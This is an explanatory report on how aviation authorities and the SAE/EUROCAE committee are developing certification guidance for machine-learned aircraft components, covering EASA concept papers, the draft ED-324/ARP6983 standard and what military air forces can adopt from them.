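# Civil aviation guidance on certifying machine learning and its use by military air forces

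## How aircraft software is certified and why learned components do not fit

Certification is an aviation authority's formal finding that an aircraft, or a part of one, meets the applicable safety requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes that finding for most civil aircraft designs in the EU, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes it in the United States. Their methods for software were developed for programs that engineers write by hand. In machine learning, a computer instead derives the program's behaviour from examples. Since 2021 EASA has published non-binding guidance, called concept papers, on how a manufacturer could show that a machine-learned component is safe enough to fly. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing a standard for the same purpose. Air forces face the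 same technical problem and can read most of this work. Whether they can build on it depends on how civil certification works and where machine learning does not fit it.

### What the authority certifies

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, treats all certification as scrutiny of an argument. The manufacturer makes claims about safety and offers evidence, and the authority judges whether the evidence supports them. For a new airliner, the authority first settles which regulations and special conditions apply. The manufacturer then proposes its means of compliance, the methods it will use to show that the design meets those requirements.

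The FAA certifies complete aircraft and engines rather than software by itself, because dangerous situations often come from interactions between systems that designers thought of as separate. Rushby cites an incident in which false signals from the thrust reversers led the slats on the wing's leading edge to retract during take-off. For the same reason, a neural network cannot be certified on its own. The manufacturer has to show how the network's mistakes would affect the aircraft.

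### From a failure to an assurance level

The safety assessment begins with the aircraft's functions, such as braking or navigation. For each function, engineers ask what happens if it is lost, works incorrectly, or operates when it should not. Loss is often the least severe of these. Each outcome is a failure condition, which engineers classify by its effect on the aeroplane and on people. The class determines how rare the condition must be and how rigorously developers must work on the systems behind it. This level of rigour is called the development assurance level (DAL). Under the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011), the manufacturer proposes the levels and justifies them in its certification plan.

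The categories and probabilities below for large aeroplanes come from the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance the agency issued in August 2024 with a revised binding rule. The probabilities are averages per flight hour, and each is an approximate limit, given as an order of magnitude.

| DAL | Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ or less |
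| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too overloaded to work reliably; a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 10⁻³ or less, with no analysis required |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None |

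Catastrophic conditions carry a further rule: no single failure may cause one.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ is less scientific than it looks. Rushby gives a derivation that assumes 100 aircraft of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. It also assumes that each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those 100 conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, the probability of each must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. An older accident record gives the same figure, with one serious accident per million hours and a tenth of those accidents due to systems, spread over 100 conditions. Production runs now reach the thousands, so the assumptions are out of date, but authorities kept the number as an aid to judgement. The FAA warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a condition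 is extremely improbable.

### Four standards and one line of code

Engineers can use probabilities to assess parts that wear out or break, but software does neither. When software goes wrong, the cause is a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, which the FAA's guidance calls an "error" and distinguishes from a "failure". Engineers once found errors by testing a system exhaustively. A complex system has too many states for that, so the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors. Developers do more of this work when the possible consequences are worse.

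Four industry standards guide certification. ARP4761A gives methods for assessing safety, including fault trees, which break an accident down into the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the aircraft and its systems. Engineers following it check that the requirements are the right ones (validation) and that the design meets them (verification). They then assign requirements and assurance levels to individual items. DO-178C covers software items, and DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware. The authorities accept all four standards as means of compliance, but the law does not require them. A manufacturer may propose another method, though the authorities may refuse it.

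The first DO-178 appeared in 1982. The current version, DO-178C, is the most relevant here, and its committee finished it in 2011 as an update of DO-178B, the 1992 edition. It gives developers a list of objectives and a good deal of freedom in how to meet them. DO-178B set 66 objectives at Level A, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D, and reserved some of them for people independent of the development team.

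Traceability holds the whole thing together. Take an invented landing-gear warning:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down |
| High-level software requirement | Turn the gear warning on when radio altitude is below 500 feet and the gear-locked signal is false; otherwise turn it off |
| Low-level requirement | On every cycle, compare `alt_ft` with 500, read `gear_locked`, and set `gear_warn` accordingly |
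| Source code | `gear_warn = (alt_ft < 500) && !gear_locked;` |
| Tests | 480 feet, unlocked: warning. 480 feet, locked: no warning. 520 feet, unlocked: no warning |

Developers record the links between these steps so that a reviewer can trace a line of code back to the reason for it, or a requirement forward to its test. They need only the high-level requirements at Level D, but also the low-level ones from Level C upwards. The three tests above also meet the strictest coverage criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, which applies at Level A and requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so a line that no test reaches probably doesn't implement any requirement.

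The chain cannot show that 500 feet was the right number. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed DO-178C's implicit argument for the FAA in *Explicate ’78* and found that it depends heavily on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements. From incident reports, Rushby concludes that essentially all flight-software failures come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Tracing therefore seems to work very well for ensuring that code meets its requirements.

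Holloway and Graydon also found many places where neither DO-178C nor its companion volume explains why the listed evidence should be sufficient, which makes it hard to replace any of that evidence. Coverage testing, for example, checks the code thoroughly, forces engineers to write detailed requirements and exposes unreachable code. A substitute that only checked the code thoroughly would weaken the process without anyone noticing.

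### What changes when behaviour comes from data

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In supervised learning, developers collect examples labelled with the right answer, such as camera images with the runway marked. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which developers split the examples into training, validation and test sets. A training program runs batches of the training set through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After each full pass through the training set, the developers check the loss on the validation set to catch a network that is memorising its examples. They use the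 test set only on the finished model. For use on an aircraft, they then freeze the weights, and any later change reopens the entire qualification.

A runway detector can be only partly traced to its requirements, unlike the gear warning. The code that runs the network is a few loops of multiplication, and an engineer can link each loop to a requirement. But the knowledge of what a runway looks like is stored in the weights, of which there may be millions, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Monzon Diaz's *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* describes machine learning as an inversion of ordinary programming, because people supply the desired behaviour and get rules instead of writing rules to get behaviour.

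*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reviews the existing standards one by one to determine which parts still apply to machine learning. In its account, the data takes over the role of the low-level requirements, and a gap remains between what the requirements specify and what the model does. Full line coverage also means little, because a single image can exercise nearly every line of a network's code. Studies that measured neurons instead of lines did not get comparable coverage of the behaviour.

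Machine learning also blurs the distinction between error and failure. If a model is required to recognise an object with 98 per cent probability and does so on the developers' data, then in the other 2 per cent of cases nobody made a mistake in the ordinary sense and nothing broke. Performance can also decline in service because operating conditions come to differ from the training data, even if the developers did everything right. This decline is a random process over time, like hardware failure, but ageing alone does not explain it. How to calculate a reliability figure that engineers could enter in a fault tree is still an open research question.

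Redundancy, the traditional remedy, is less dependable for learned components. Aircraft designers often combine several lower-assurance channels into a higher-assurance function, provided that the channels fail independently. Two networks trained on similar images may well fail to detect the same things. Luettig and colleagues ask how developers could make models dissimilar in training data, structure and starting values, but they report no proof that the models would fail independently. Certifying the chips under DO-254 is a separate difficulty because specialised machine learning processors are complex, some of their features are non-deterministic, and vendors are reluctant to disclose how they work.

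There is a deeper way to see the mismatch. DO-178C produces evidence of correctness, while the safety targets are rates of failure, and it is not obvious how more of the former buys less of the latter. Rushby bridges the two with an inequality, here in its simplest form:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect)

"Perfect" means that the software will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and test it at random until they can support a low probability of failure. Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on a low probability of imperfection. Rushby doubts that Level A work gets this probability down to 10⁻⁹ and suggests that 10⁻⁴ is plausible, with heavy testing of the whole aircraft providing much of the remaining assurance.

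A learned component removes the factor in the inequality that aviation prefers to rely on, because a detector that is right 98 per cent of the time is imperfect by specification. Unless other equipment compensates for its mistakes, the case for its safety depends entirely on statistical testing. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the target for a major failure condition, with 90 per cent confidence takes about 230,000 representative flight hours without a failure, or 26 years of flying around the clock.

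Aviation already accepts probabilistic systems. Luettig and colleagues cite satellite navigation, which has an accuracy requirement that must hold 95 per cent of the time, and automatic landing, where a manufacturer can show compliance with at least 46 successful approaches. (By simple arithmetic, 46 successes in a row support a success rate of about 95 per cent at 90 per cent confidence.) A frozen network also gives the same output for the same input every time. The obstacle for learned components is therefore the range of possible inputs, rather than probability as such or randomness inside the machine. Engineers know to vary weight, centre of gravity, wind and the ground equipment in a landing trial, but nobody has an equally short list for everything that might appear in a camera image.

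### The industry's statement of concerns

SAE International and EUROCAE formed their joint committee in 2019. Its first product was a 61-page statement of concerns, which SAE published as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE as ER-022. SAE's edition is dated 30 April 2021, and EUROCAE lists its own under 31 December 2020. In it, the committee reviewed the existing standards for software, hardware and systems, assessed whether they were compatible with the way developers build machine learning, and outlined what a new standard would need.

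*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee for an FAA meeting, lists a few ways machine learning differs from conventional engineering. Machine learning starts from data rather than from knowledge that people have written down. Humans produce conventional designs for other humans to read and audit, but people cannot directly understand a complex learned model. Source code also traces back to functional requirements, while the low-level design that a machine develops does not, or at least not directly.

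The committee proposes to leave ARP4754B, DO-178C and DO-254 in place and apply the new standard only to the machine learning constituent, meaning one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. According to Monzon Diaz, EASA also concluded that assurance based on requirements cannot cover learned elements, and proposed "learning assurance" instead, with a W-shaped development process that adds a second V to the traditional one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran until September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify systems that use machine learning with confidence.

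### Why none of this binds an air force

EASA has no authority over military flying. Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law, excludes aircraft "while carrying out military, customs, police, search and rescue" and similar activities under the control of a member state. The exclusion depends on the activity, not the type of aircraft, and also covers the parts, personnel and organisations involved. Military aircraft need approval from a national military airworthiness authority, which sets its own requirements.

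Member states must still ensure that their military flights are conducted with "due regard" to the regulation's safety objectives and, where appropriate, are safely separated from other aircraft. A state can also opt in by placing some or all of its military activities under chosen sections of the regulation, including those on airworthiness and on unmanned aircraft, if it considers that the provisions can be applied effectively. It must then notify the European Commission and EASA and give its reasons. The Commission can object, and the state can withdraw at any time.

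Civil guidance therefore applies to a military aircraft only if a military authority adopts it, as several already do with DO-178C for conventional software. An authority that does the same for machine learning also adopts a scale designed for passenger safety. The categories in the table measure deaths, injuries, crew workload and lost safety margins, but not mission failure. The FAA's guidance also excludes sabotage and "other similar intentional acts" from its definition of an external event, so the probabilities do not account for an enemy trying to deceive a sensor.

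## The published documents, their legal status and who can read them

A military authority that wants to borrow from civil practice has two sets of texts to work with. EASA has published guidance and a first proposal for rules, and the SAE International and EUROCAE committee is drafting its standard. In autumn 2026, neither set was complete and no part of either was legally binding.

### EASA's guidance from 2020 to 2024

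EASA formed an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published its first roadmap in February 2020. The roadmap, a work plan for machine learning, sorted applications into three levels and named four "building blocks" of trustworthy AI, which EASA developed in more detail over the following years.

EASA also ran two studies with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, under the name CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks). Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* says they covered visual landing guidance and visual detection of other aircraft. The first study defined "learning assurance", according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. Both of the concept papers that followed used the landing system as a worked example. This probably helps explain why the guidance is most detailed for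 supervised learning.

Concept paper Issue 1 came out in December 2021 and covered only systems that assist a person. It turned the building blocks into numbered objectives that a manufacturer would have to meet, with suggested means of compliance where EASA had any. EASA described it as usable but not definitive and compared it to a Swiss Army knife for applicants who could not wait for formal rules.

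EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) widened the plan to include statistical methods, hybrid methods and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from rules and facts that people have written down. EASA did this because aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants from machine learning back to knowledge-based systems. The agency also judged that a system that keeps learning in flight is incompatible with current certification processes.

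EASA published Issue 2 in March 2024. It has 283 pages, compared with 174 in Issue 1, and adds guidance on systems that share work with a person and a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data. At first, EASA will accept supervised learning only in constituents that contain no items at DAL A or B, and unsupervised learning only at DAL D. Designers also may not lower the level of an item inside the constituent, which rules out one of the usual benefits of redundancy. EASA attributed these limits to the shortage of operating experience and the lack of accepted methods for meeting the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

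The Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project was meant to supply some of those methods. EASA managed it for the European Commission. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out over two years. EASA has published the final report.

### What is binding, and where the rules stand

A concept paper is not binding by itself, but EASA may apply its material to a particular project through a certification review item, a document that records how the agency and the applicant will settle an issue. By May 2023 EASA was already applying its papers to certification projects through special conditions, which the applicant must satisfy.

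The push for formal rules came from the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. For aircraft it works indirectly, through an article that amends aviation's basic law so that future aviation rules take those requirements into account. EASA therefore has to write an aviation version. (The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so air forces have no such deadline.)

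EASA is doing this under a rulemaking task numbered RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four subtasks:

1. Propose a regulatory framework for trustworthy AI in aviation.
2. Write general means of compliance and guidance to go with it.
3. Adapt the rules of the aviation domains that the AI Act names.
4. Adapt the rules of other domains, such as aerodromes.

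EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. These cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any technology. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to individual domains.

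EASA had not published that second proposal by 10 September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the comment period on the first had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. The terms of reference list 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, from initial airworthiness to ground handling. EASA can issue specifications and means of compliance on its own authority, but the European Commission has to adopt changes to the regulations, so binding requirements will probably not arrive soon.

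The underlying law has also changed since the November 2025 proposal. On 16 June, the European Parliament (2026) voted to amend the AI Act and aviation's basic regulation as part of a package to simplify the EU's AI rules. The Official Journal of the European Union published the result on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Any quotation from the proposal about its legal basis therefore needs checking against the amended text.

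### The AI levels

EASA's levels describe how authority is divided between a system and its user. Issue 2 splits each of the three original levels in two. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0, for automation that has no link to a decision. The examples below are invented and all use the same runway camera.

| Level | Division of authority | Example |
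|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional automation | The system processes information without direct contact with the user | Sorts recorded approaches by weather |
| 1A: human augmentation | The system presents information; the pilot decides and acts | Outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | The system helps the pilot choose; the pilot decides and acts | Recommends abandoning the landing |
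| 2A: cooperation | The system carries out tasks allotted to it in advance, and the pilot can override it | Flies the climb-out when the pilot orders it |
| 2B: collaboration | The system and the pilot work towards a shared goal and adjust the plan together; the pilot can override | Proposes another runway, revises the plan with the pilot and flies it |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The system decides and acts while a person monitors, possibly from far away | Lands a drone with a remote operator watching |
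| 3B: unsupervised automation | The system decides and acts with nobody supervising | Lands a drone after its radio link fails |

At Level 1, a person always carries out the action. At Level 2, the system can select and perform actions, but the user keeps full oversight and stays accountable for the operation. Level 3 removes some or all of that oversight, and EASA accepts that it will have to reconsider who is accountable.

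The definition of Level 3B has changed. The 2023 roadmap defined it as decisions that a person cannot override, for example when a drone loses its control link. EASA added that the AI Act's article on human oversight might need to change before anyone could field such a product. Issue 2 instead defines the level by whether anyone supervises the system. A drone that can continue its mission after jamming cuts the link would fall under either definition, so a case at the far end of the civil scale is routine for an air force.

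The autonomy level does not measure danger, so a Level 1 display that a crew relies on to land in fog could need a higher development assurance level (DAL) than a Level 3 drone over empty sea. EASA uses both scales to decide which objectives apply and how thoroughly the applicant must meet them. A military programme that reported only its autonomy level would therefore give an incomplete classification.

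### The four parts of the framework

The trustworthiness analysis comes first, and EASA requires it in full for every application. The applicant describes what the system is for and assigns its level, then carries out safety, security and ethics-based assessments. The first two follow existing aviation practice, with additions for AI.

AI assurance covers the core engineering work. Its main component is learning assurance, the planned work on data, training and verification that replaces line-by-line tracing. AI assurance also includes recording data and giving developers, certifiers and accident investigators the detailed explanations they need of how the model works.

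The human factors part covers the pilot or controller, who needs a different kind of explanation, short enough and early enough to use. It also covers interface design, the handling of errors and failures, and how people and systems share tasks. EASA warned in its 2026 paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because users may trust a system too much or too little.

The safety risk mitigation part of the framework applies when an applicant cannot explain or verify a model as fully as the objectives require. The applicant then has to deal with the remaining risk by other means. EASA concedes in this part that engineers may not always manage to open the "AI black box". EASA's 2026 summary has no separate heading for safety risk mitigation and lists transparency in its place, so a military authority that worked from the summary alone could miss it.

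Most of this would carry over to a military aircraft with modest changes, except the ethics assessment. That assessment derives from guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019, and its questions fall under seven headings: human control, technical soundness, handling of personal data, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. None of these concerns the use of force, so a military authority would have to put its own legal review in the assessment's place. Slides that EASA presented in November 2025 show it moving the question of over-reliance from ethics to human factors, where it seems to belong, while keeping the objective on environmental impact.

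### What proposed Issue 3 adds

EASA released a draft of Issue 3, the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) lists three additions: reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, in which the user may be remote or absent. Artificial general intelligence remains out of scope.

Reinforcement learning needs separate treatment because it has no labelled data set to inspect. A program called an agent acts in an environment, usually simulated, and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Its parameters change over many trials until the rewards stop improving. An assessor therefore has to examine the simulator and the reward formula, rather than the images and labels used for a runway detector. Issue 2 had deferred the whole subject to a later edition.

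People can read the rules in a symbolic AI system, but its behaviour is still contained in a knowledge base, and EASA noted in its 2023 roadmap that it is hard to show that such a base is complete and correct.

EASA calls this draft a "vector of exploration". The terms of reference for RMT.0742 are based on Issue 2, and the first rule proposal covers only systems that assist people or work with them. The material most relevant to autonomous combat aircraft is therefore the least settled that EASA has published, and no rule proposal yet covers it.

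### The SAE and EUROCAE committee

The committee is formally two groups, SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114, which meet together. Its contributors come from industry, aviation authorities and universities. WG-114's chairs work for Airbus and Thales, and its secretary works for Simmonds Precision Products. About 40 people attended the committee's 24th plenary in person, in Brazil in December 2023, and more than 100 joined online, according to SAE International's *SAE Update* (2024). The committee was then working on draft 5B.

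After the statement of concerns, the committee published a 25-page classification of AI techniques in December 2024, numbered AIR6987 by SAE and ER-027 by EUROCAE. According to the catalogue entry for SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), the report is not meant to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. Neither this report nor the statement of concerns gives manufacturers a method to follow.

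The method is to come from ED-324/ARP6983, whose first issue will cover only supervised models that stay frozen in service, up to DAL C. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why the committee thought a new document was necessary. It compares existing standards and guidelines from various fields with the committee's draft objectives for learning assurance, and finds that only three cover more than half of the objectives. This is not surprising, since the committee wrote the objectives and Kaakai is one of its chairs, but it does suggest that the committee could not simply have adopted an existing text.

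EUROCAE had not published the standard by late October 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the group's web page, still listed it then as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The date has slipped repeatedly:

| When the target was given | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2025 |
| August 2025 | June 2026 |
| April 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| October 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

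The first entry comes from an SAE director whom EUROCAE (2024) quoted when the taxonomy was published, and the second comes from the committee's slides for the FAA.

The number of comments explains at least part of the delay. SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA in August 2025 that SAE's first ballot, which closed on 7 April, had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation on 1 August 2025, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026. In April 2026, EUROCAE's *Broadcast 24* (2026) reported that the group had worked through all the "non-concurrence" comments, which register formal disagreement with a draft. Fundamental disputes therefore seem to be over, although the date moved again afterwards.

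The supporting reports are also unfinished, and some will come later than the standard. EUROCAE lists studies of human factors and information security for the end of 2026, and worked use cases, supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027. The use cases had been due in the second quarter of 2026. Their absence will hurt smaller authorities most, because outsiders usually learn to apply a standard of this kind from examples.

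The draft has had two titles. The older one refers to "Aeronautical Products Implementing AI", and the newer one to systems "implemented with Machine Learning", which is closer to what the document covers. SAE's number for the draft also changed from AS6983 to ARP6983, where AS denotes a standard and ARP a recommended practice.

The committee wants regulators to recognise the finished document as a means of compliance. EASA has partly done this by referring to the draft in NPA 2025-07.

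### How the FAA's approach differs

EASA wrote its own objectives while the industry committee was still drafting, and it is now turning them into rules because EU law requires it. The FAA has relied more on the committee and on research. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles, such as starting with low-risk uses and treating a frozen model differently from one that keeps learning. The roadmap has no list of objectives like the one in EASA's concept papers.

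The committee presented its draft at an FAA technical exchange meeting on machine learning in August 2025. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a US research project, reviews verification methods and does not set policy. If the FAA treats ARP6983 as it treated DO-178C, it will recognise the finished standard in an advisory circular, perhaps adding its own conditions.

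The two approaches may well converge on the same engineering text, because both agencies take part in the standards work and the committee has kept its draft aligned with EASA's first two concept papers. But EASA's framework also includes ethics and extensive human factors guidance, while issue 1 of the standard leaves human factors and information security to separate reports. A military authority that follows the European route has more published guidance to use now, but also more to remove. One that follows the American route has to either wait for the standard, which the committee was due to finish in 2025, or write its own objectives in the meantime.

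### Who can read what

| Text | Who can read it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| EASA roadmaps, concept papers, rule proposal and MLEAP report | Anyone | Free download |
| Consultation draft of ED-324, August to mid-September 2025 | Anyone who registered with EUROCAE | Registration for consultation access only |
| Published SAE and EUROCAE reports | Any buyer | Paid; full EUROCAE members get EUROCAE's editions free |
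| One EUROCAE working group and its finished documents | Limited members | €700 a year for a person, €950 for an organisation |
| All EUROCAE working groups, with drafts and minutes | Full members | €1,000 to €28,000 a year, depending on turnover |

EASA allows anyone to reproduce the 2023 roadmap with acknowledgement. The concept papers are also free to read, but EASA marks them as proprietary, so a military authority that wanted to copy whole objectives into its own regulations would do well to ask first.

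EASA promotes the material abroad. In September 2026, it presented its framework to a conference of Asia-Pacific directors general of civil aviation in Kuala Lumpur as a source of shared terms and questions for oversight. It said it did not expect other authorities to copy its model unchanged.

The consultation on ED-324 gave outsiders the widest access to the industry-side documents. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited non-members to register, read the draft and send comments. Anyone who did so has seen most of what the standard will contain, except for changes made since. The final version will cost money but will hardly be restricted, as a Finnish standards shop already offers SAE International's *SAE AIR6988* to the public.

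Members get earlier and fuller access, for a fee any state could afford. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also describes a candidate membership, which gives access to one group's workspace for a three-month trial. The published terms contain no nationality requirement. EUROCAE had 478 members at the end of 2025, 23 per cent of them from outside the area of the European Civil Aviation Conference. The members include NATO headquarters, the European Defence Agency, the German Military Aviation Authority and Canada's Department of National Defence. They also include two companies of CETC, China's state-owned military electronics group, and subsidiaries of the aircraft maker COMAC and the drone maker DJI. The membership list does not show who belongs to WG-114, but full members may join as many groups as they like, and one of the CETC companies is a full member.

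EUROCAE checks some of its work against export controls. Its group on antennas that resist jamming has been preparing an internal report on compliance with international export rules. The group revised its programme after the United States relaxed its own rules in September 2025. EUROCAE mentions no similar check in its accounts of the machine learning group.

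## From an aircraft function to a learned component with stated limits

EASA's concept papers and the draft of ED-324/ARP6983 both use the W-shaped process, which begins with a function the aircraft needs and ends with a tested component on board. Much of the later evidence depends on early decisions about which part of the function to give to a learned model and in what conditions the model has to work.

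### The W-shaped process

Conventional development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to design and code, then back up through tests of the code, the equipment and the whole system. EASA and Daedalean added a second V in their first CoDANN study, published in March 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes each step. The table combines its account with the objectives in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper.

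| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the constituent | System requirements, safety assessment, concept of operations | Requirements for the constituent and its data; its operational design domain (ODD) |
| Data management | The ODD and the data requirements | Separate training, validation and test sets |
| Learning process management | Constituent requirements and data sets | Performance measures, candidate model designs, a strategy for choosing among them, a training environment |
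| Model training | Candidate designs, training and validation sets | One trained model |
| Learning process verification | Trained model and test set | Measured performance, an estimate of how well the model generalises, known failure cases |
| Model implementation | Trained model and details of the aircraft's computer | A version of the model that runs on that computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | The version for the aircraft | Evidence of its accuracy, running time and memory use; an integrated constituent |
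| Independent data and learning verification | Data sets and records of how developers used them | Confirmation that the data met its requirements and that developers used it correctly |
| Requirements verification | The integrated system | Evidence that the system meets its requirements |

Training is at the bottom of the first V and implementation at the bottom of the second. Existing system standards cover the two ends of the W, where engineers set the system's requirements and later verify them. Parts without machine learning follow an ordinary V in parallel.

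Developers rarely go through the steps once in order. If a runway detector fails at dusk, they may have to collect more images, narrow the ODD or change the model, and then retrain it. EASA therefore asks for a plan at the start that covers every learning assurance objective. It also requires developers to send any new requirement back to the safety assessment. For instance, a limit on camera blur may not trace to anything in the original system requirements, but it could affect how often the detector fails.

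The second V is there because developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller computer in the aircraft. Existing standards check software and hardware items separately. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that such checks cannot show whether the installed model still behaves like the trained one. Engineers have to test that after integration.

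The three authors, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also report that the FAA thinks the draft standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished product. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The W-shaped process includes tests of the installed model, so the disagreement seems to be about how much credit a developer should get for good records of the earlier steps.

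### Allocating a function to a constituent

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have worked through the early steps for a collision avoidance system. Their paper, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, applies EASA's objectives to PYCASX, an experimental system modelled on two versions of ACAS X. ACAS X tells pilots how to avoid an imminent mid-air collision. It takes its advice from precalculated tables that are hard to fit into the memory of certified avionics. Neural networks can compress the tables but introduce errors, so the proposed design adds a small lookup table to correct them.

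EASA asks the applicant to start by identifying the system's users, what they will do with it and what expertise they have. The applicant then writes a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system, including scenarios in which it performs badly. Engineers also carry out a functional analysis, in which they break each function into smaller ones, assign these to pieces of equipment and mark the pieces that will contain a learned model.

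PYCASX has three main functions: locating its own aircraft and others nearby, working out whether a collision is imminent and what to do about it, and presenting the advice to the pilots. It uses machine learning only to calculate the best advice. The position sensors, the calculation of the closest point of approach, the choice between conflicting advisories and the cockpit display are conventional. Werner and colleagues divided the learned part into two constituents, one for climbing and descending and the other for turning, because each needs its own data.

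EASA introduced the machine learning constituent as a level between the system and the individual item, because a network is hard to assess apart from the software that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs. The constituent has its own safety, security, functional and interface requirements. It also needs operational requirements, such as detecting inputs from outside its operational design domain (ODD).

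A constituent can fit into the architecture in two ways, according to the committee's slides for the FAA. It can be what SAE International and EUROCAE describe as a container of items, for example a conventional program that prepares the inputs and a separate processor that runs the network. It can also be part of a single item, such as a network inside a larger, otherwise conventional program. EASA's definition in Issue 2 covers only the container. Engineers would probably compare the installed model with the trained one across several pieces of equipment in a container, but within the larger program when the constituent is part of an item.

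### How the constituent gets its assurance level

The ordinary safety assessment sets a constituent's development assurance level, regardless of the model's complexity. Aviation standards distinguish the level of a function (FDAL) from the level of each item that implements it (IDAL), according to The Air Current's glossary of certification terms. Under EASA's current limits, an item inside a constituent cannot have a lower level than its function.

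This could be a serious obstacle for PYCASX. Werner and colleagues do not assign it a level, but wrong advice could send one aircraft towards another. If a safety assessment classed that failure as hazardous, the function would be at DAL B, and the correcting table could not justify a lower level for the networks if it were inside the same constituent. EASA's wording does not make clear whether it could if the designers put it outside.

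Collins Aerospace chose a much easier case for its first application to the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level function, at DAL D, uses a small neural network to suggest efficient altitudes, which the pilot decides whether to follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then agreed a method of compliance in an issue paper, a document for settling novel questions in a single project. It did not relax any requirements on the grounds that the network was only part of a larger program. The case shows that existing procedures can handle a learned component whose mistakes do little harm, but it gives little guidance for one like PYCASX.

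### What Issue 1 of the standard covers

The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management, but covers only frozen, supervised models up to DAL C. If the hazard assessment results in a higher level, a developer cannot use the standard.

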